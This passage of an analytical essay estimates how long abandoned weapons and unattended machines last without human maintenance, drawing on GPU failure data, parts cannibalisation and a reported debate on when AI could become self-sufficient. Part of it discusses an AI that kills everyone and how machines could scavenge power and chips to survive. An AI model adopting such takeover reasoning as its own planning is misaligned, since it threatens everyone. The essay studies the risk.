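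Engineers at Columbia University went further that month, with robots made entirely of interchangeable modules. Each module is a bar with magnetic ends that can crawl by stretching and shrinking, and several can join into a larger robot. One robot picked up an extra module, used it as a walking stick and went downhill about two thirds faster. The modules are small and weak, though, and people built all of them.

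Before a robot can replace a failed part, it has to identify which part failed. Computers are good at finding faults in other computers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a tool that Meta uses on clusters of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that froze a job. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few servers in the rest.

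The faults in this test were obvious because everything stopped, but other faults let a system keep running. In a real job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions came from faulty numbers, such as those from a server that made arithmetic errors without reporting them. Meta's engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. A weapon has similar hidden faults and fewer sensors to find them, so a sentry gun whose sight had shifted by two degrees would report no fault.

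Nobody has come close to demonstrating a robot that makes all its own spare parts. Ukrainian soldiers print plastic drone parts near the front, but they buy the motors, chips and battery cells, mostly from Chinese factories. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has long run a plant in which robots assemble other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. People still deliver the bearings, magnets and circuit boards, and they service the plant.

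### The breakdowns that robots can't fix

If robots can repair most of an abandoned weapon's breakdowns, the weapon lasts until it has one they can't repair. As with software restarts, its mean life is the mean time between breakdowns divided by the share that robots can't fix. A weapon that breaks down every 1,000 hours runs for 42 days on average without repairs. If robots can fix 90% of the breakdowns, it runs for 10,000 hours, or 14 months. If they can fix 99%, it runs for more than 11 years.

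The last few percent of a mechanic's job matter most to how long the weapon lasts. A robot that did 90% of the job would add a year to the weapon's life, while one that did 99% would add a decade. The last few percent are also the hardest to automate, because they include the faults that nobody foresaw.

The formula assumes that the repair robots keep working and that the supply of parts is unlimited. The robots can repair each other while there are plenty of them, but the last one has no other robot to repair it.

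### Cannibalisation

When spare parts run out, mechanics take good parts from broken machines to repair others of the same type. Armed forces routinely do this, which is called cannibalisation, even when their supply chains are working. GAO reported in 2001 that the US Navy and Air Force had recorded about 850,000 cases in five years, which took about 5.3 million extra hours of work, or roughly six hours each. The job takes longer than an ordinary repair because mechanics have to remove the part from the donor aircraft and later fit a new one there, and they sometimes damage parts in the process.

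Fleets under embargo, like the Taliban's aircraft and Iran's Tomcats, depend much more on parts taken from their other aircraft. When sanctions cut Russia off from Airbus and Boeing parts in 2022, a government plan advised airlines to strip some of their foreign aircraft for parts so that two thirds of the foreign fleet could fly until at least 2025, Reuters reported. Russian airlines also got parts through other countries, so we can't tell how well the plan would have worked without smuggling.

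The gain from machines maintaining other machines can be very large. Suppose an army abandons 100 identical robots, each with ten different parts, all of which it needs to work. There are no spares, and every year 10% of the working parts of each kind fail, whether or not the robot is running.

Suppose 100 robots each have ten different parts, and each part independently has a 90% chance of lasting a year. After a year, each robot has a 0.9^10 = 35% chance that all its parts still work, so about 35 robots work if no parts are reused. But about 900 of the 1,000 parts are still good, and about 550 of those are in the 65 broken robots. If a perfect mechanic moves parts between robots, the number of working robots equals the number of surviving parts of the scarcest kind. On average, about 90 of each kind survive, but chance leaves the scarcest kind with about 85, so about 85 robots would work.

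| Years | Working robots, no reuse | Working robots, with reuse | With reuse, if one kind of part fails at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 85 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 75 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 66 | 22 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 51 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 28 | fewer than 1 |

Half of the robots stop within eight months if parts are not reused, but it takes about five years if they are. Without reuse, each robot is a series system, as described earlier, so the failure rates of all its parts add up. A mechanic who can swap parts freely avoids most of this combined effect, so a fleet of machines with ten kinds of part declines about a tenth as fast.

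The last column shows the limit of swapping parts. One kind of part, perhaps the battery, fails faster than the rest, so the number of working robots equals the number of good batteries. After five years there are eight good batteries and about 59 good parts of each other kind. Eight of each kind are in the working robots, and the other 51 are useless. If all the batteries died at the same age, the whole fleet would stop that day, however skillfully parts were swapped.

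If the scarcest part wears only while running, the mechanic can make the supply last longer by running fewer robots at a time. A hundred motors that each last 1,000 hours on average can provide about 100,000 hours of work. A hundred robots running all day would use most of that in a couple of months. Running ten at a time could make it last 14 months, and one at a time over 11 years. This doesn't work for rubber, glue or rechargeable cells, which also age in storage.

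Most of these calculations overestimate what a robot mechanic could do. Parts can break during removal, and some electronics work only in the machine the manufacturer paired them with. The table also leaves out a human mechanic's ability to improvise, for example by cutting a gasket from an old tyre.

### The argument that machines need people

Cannibalisation uses up a stock, so machines would have to replace what they use to run indefinitely. Some people who study the risks from advanced AI have argued about how far off that is. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed a definition of a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if the AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly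 died.

Cotra wrote that today's systems clearly can't operate robots that maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. To make more copies, they would eventually also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch chips. She thought they might manage this within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, published an argument that machines still depend heavily on people. Its steps are roughly these:

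1. AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate.
2. Countless parts of that grid can break, and people make and fit the replacements.
3. GPUs last about five to seven years.
4. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers.
5. So an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, unless it had first shown that it could do all of this work.

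The argument is about whether an AI with long-term goals would want to kill everyone, not how long weapons last, and it allows that an AI without such goals might do so anyway. A sentry gun has no plans for the future, so the prospect of its own breakdown can't deter it. But the first four steps of the argument also apply to abandoned weapons.

Critics reply that the machines could use equipment people left behind. A computer with its own solar panel doesn't need the grid, which would fail within days, and solar panels can work for 30 years. There are GPUs in houses, shops and data centres, and millions of new ones in warehouses. Even a clumsy robot could collect them, and if it broke, another robot could repair it. On this view the machines would have decades to learn how to make chips, and they could start with slow, simple methods that no company would find profitable.

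The reply solves the electricity problem if someone or something rewires the panels, since most home solar systems shut off when the grid does. It also requires a computer as clever as a very good engineer, which no weapon has. Even if both conditions were met, its success would depend partly on how long the hardware lasts.

### How long unattended computers last

The best test of running machines without maintenance is Microsoft's undersea cylinder of servers. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, Microsoft left 855 servers unattended for 25 months and eight days, and six of them (0.7%) failed. Of 135 similar servers in an ordinary data centre, eight (5.9%) failed. Microsoft itself puts the number of undersea servers at 864.

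If those rates stayed constant, more than nine in ten of the undersea servers and just over half of those on land would still work after 20 years. The rates would surely rise as capacitors dried out, and six failures are too few for a precise estimate, but servers that nobody touches can evidently last well beyond two years. According to Microsoft, engineers would replace all the servers about every five years and take the few that failed in the meantime offline.

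Conditions in the cylinder were close to ideal for storage. It held dry nitrogen at a steady temperature, a cable from the shore supplied power, and the servers ran cooler and under lighter loads than the machines that train AI models. Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centres, told DCD that the company was looking at robots mainly because some new servers will be very heavy, and that "we need people".

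GPUs in heavy use do much worse. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, a figure repeated in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). GPU faults caused 148 of these, and GPU memory caused 72. At that rate, about 9% of GPUs would fail each year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. If the rate stayed constant, half would fail within eight years, which is not far from the AI Impacts figure.

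But training can be interrupted without a chip dying. Thousands of GPUs work in step, so one fault stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, or about once per GPU every 30,000 hours (3.4 years). These failures include faults in software, network cables and storage drives, and many clear after a reboot.

A person or another machine still has to order a reboot. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time because engineers watched the error logs, reset GPUs and replaced those that kept failing. When monitoring lapsed during testing, one memory error continued for 17 days until someone reset the GPU. The team estimated that a large system would need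 5% to 20% more servers than it uses, to cover for those under repair.

Failed parts often have to be sent away for repair. IBM found that 2% to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that many failures needed the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). At that rate, 22% to 46% of the hardware would fail within a year if nothing were repaired. Newer GPUs may also be less reliable than older ones. Memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100, which Meta used, as on its predecessor, the A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

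Titan, a supercomputer in Tennessee, ran 18,688 GPUs for about six years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports, from a study of these GPUs, that over 95% of those nearest the cold air lasted three years. At six years, over 90% of those in the coolest positions still worked, compared with a little over 60% of those in the warmest. But Titan's operators had to rework the GPUs three times, twice on the mechanical assembly and once on the circuit boards, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*.

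Much of the talk about short-lived chips is about money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working GPU becomes worthless once it costs more to run than it earns. *On GPU Depreciation*, a blog from Ornn Compute, a company that trades in computing power, reports that Microsoft retired several older types after seven to nine years, and attributes the loss of value to newer chips rather than breakdowns. Machines with no electricity bill and no competitors would have no reason to retire a chip that still worked.

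Five to seven years is probably too short for a cool, lightly used chip, and that estimate is the weakest step in the AI Impacts argument. It may be about right for a hot server that nobody resets. A drone's onboard computer falls between the two, since it runs hot but only for minutes at a time.

A huge stock of spare chips wouldn't keep the machines running indefinitely either, because stored boards all age together. Suppose the boards last 30 years on average and follow the same wear-out pattern as the β = 3 machines described earlier. With a thousand boards for every one in use, the last would fail after about 65 years. Robots that could replace dried-out capacitors would keep the boards working longer, and the machines might also work out how to make chips in that time.

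### Hands and know-how

If chips can last for decades, the main question is whether robots could do the rest of the work. Cotra and Lee disagreed about this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thought there was less than a 10% chance that AI would become self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it never would.

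Lee doubted that robots could replace human workers, mainly because they aren't durable enough. A human body works for decades, while a robot prototype may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A robot that has to return to the factory every week because its elbow motor has worn down is no substitute for a worker. Human hands also have a far better sense of touch than robot hands, which is why robots that can dance still struggle to pick things up without crushing them. Lee had seen delivery robots that seemed about to become widespread, but six years later they hadn't.

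Cotra thought the robots' "brains" were a bigger obstacle than their bodies, but that the brains were improving fast. Companies will also want to automate chip factories because they can't make chips quickly enough. Both agreed that the number, cost and repairability of robots over the next few years would be good evidence.

Lee and Cotra also disagreed about know-how. Lee thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He argued that workers know things nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems on these tasks, and that a capable enough system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

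A machine that needs power next week may not have time for trial and error. Cotra wrote in her newsletter that if people were still the ones building and repairing power stations when they died, the AI systems might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. She therefore counts an AI population as self-sufficient only if the robots are already in place.

Lee expected factories to automate 95% to 99% of each job and hire a person for the remainder. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the last 1%, that person has to be at the mine. Lee guessed that even a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people for such work. Cotra suspected that sustaining AI systems takes about that many people today, but thought the number could shrink to thousands. Similarly, an abandoned weapon could keep working only until it had a breakdown that robots couldn't fix.

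Lee's doubts about hardware seem well founded for the next few years, given how often the military robots described earlier broke down. His figure of 50 years and Cotra's of ten are much harder to defend, because both are intuitions about technology that doesn't exist yet. Yamakawa (2024) tried to be more systematic in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, listing 21 technologies that self-sustaining machines would need, from self-repair to self-replication, and concluding that complete self-sufficiency could take over a century. But his forecast relies on difficulty scores he got by asking chatbots, so the list is more useful than the forecast.

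### An arsenal with robot mechanics, and an industry that reproduces itself

In a follow-up for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined "adequacy" as the first point at which a sector would still produce something if all its people were removed. She wrote that farming, medicine and power generation had not reached it. Nobody seems to have tested this for military maintenance, but the demonstrations above suggest that it has not reached adequacy either, except in recharging small drones.

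An arsenal could pass this threshold long before an industry could. A depot with a few hundred armed robots, a store of spares, solar panels and repair robots that can swap any module would not need a mine or a chip factory. Using parts from the store and from broken robots, it could probably keep some weapons working for years, compared with weeks or months without repairs. Perishable parts would eventually stop it. Based on the earlier estimates for a cool, dry shed, it would run out of usable rechargeable batteries after about a decade even if the repair robots made no mistakes, or somewhat later if they could scavenge from civilian machines. Ammunition would also run out, possibly sooner, because nobody would be making more.

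An industry that reproduces itself could last indefinitely. Its machines would have to produce, on average, at least one replacement for each machine that fails, including those in the mines, the power supply and the rest of the supply chain. If they produced only 0.9, the population would shrink by a tenth with each generation and still die out, though more slowly than with no replacements. In an industry that sustained itself, the age of any single weapon would hardly matter, because the factories could replace it, give it new software and refill its magazine.

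No fully automated supply chain exists, and creating one would require work across the entire economy, not just better weapons. An automated repair depot needs robots that can handle a few hundred known parts, and an army might build one with technology only a little better than that of 2026. Weapons could therefore become able to outlast their crews by several years long before AI is self-sufficient, so an estimate of the later date is a poor guide to the earlier one.

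For now, the cheapest way to keep abandoned weapons working is to find people who can repair them, as the Taliban did.
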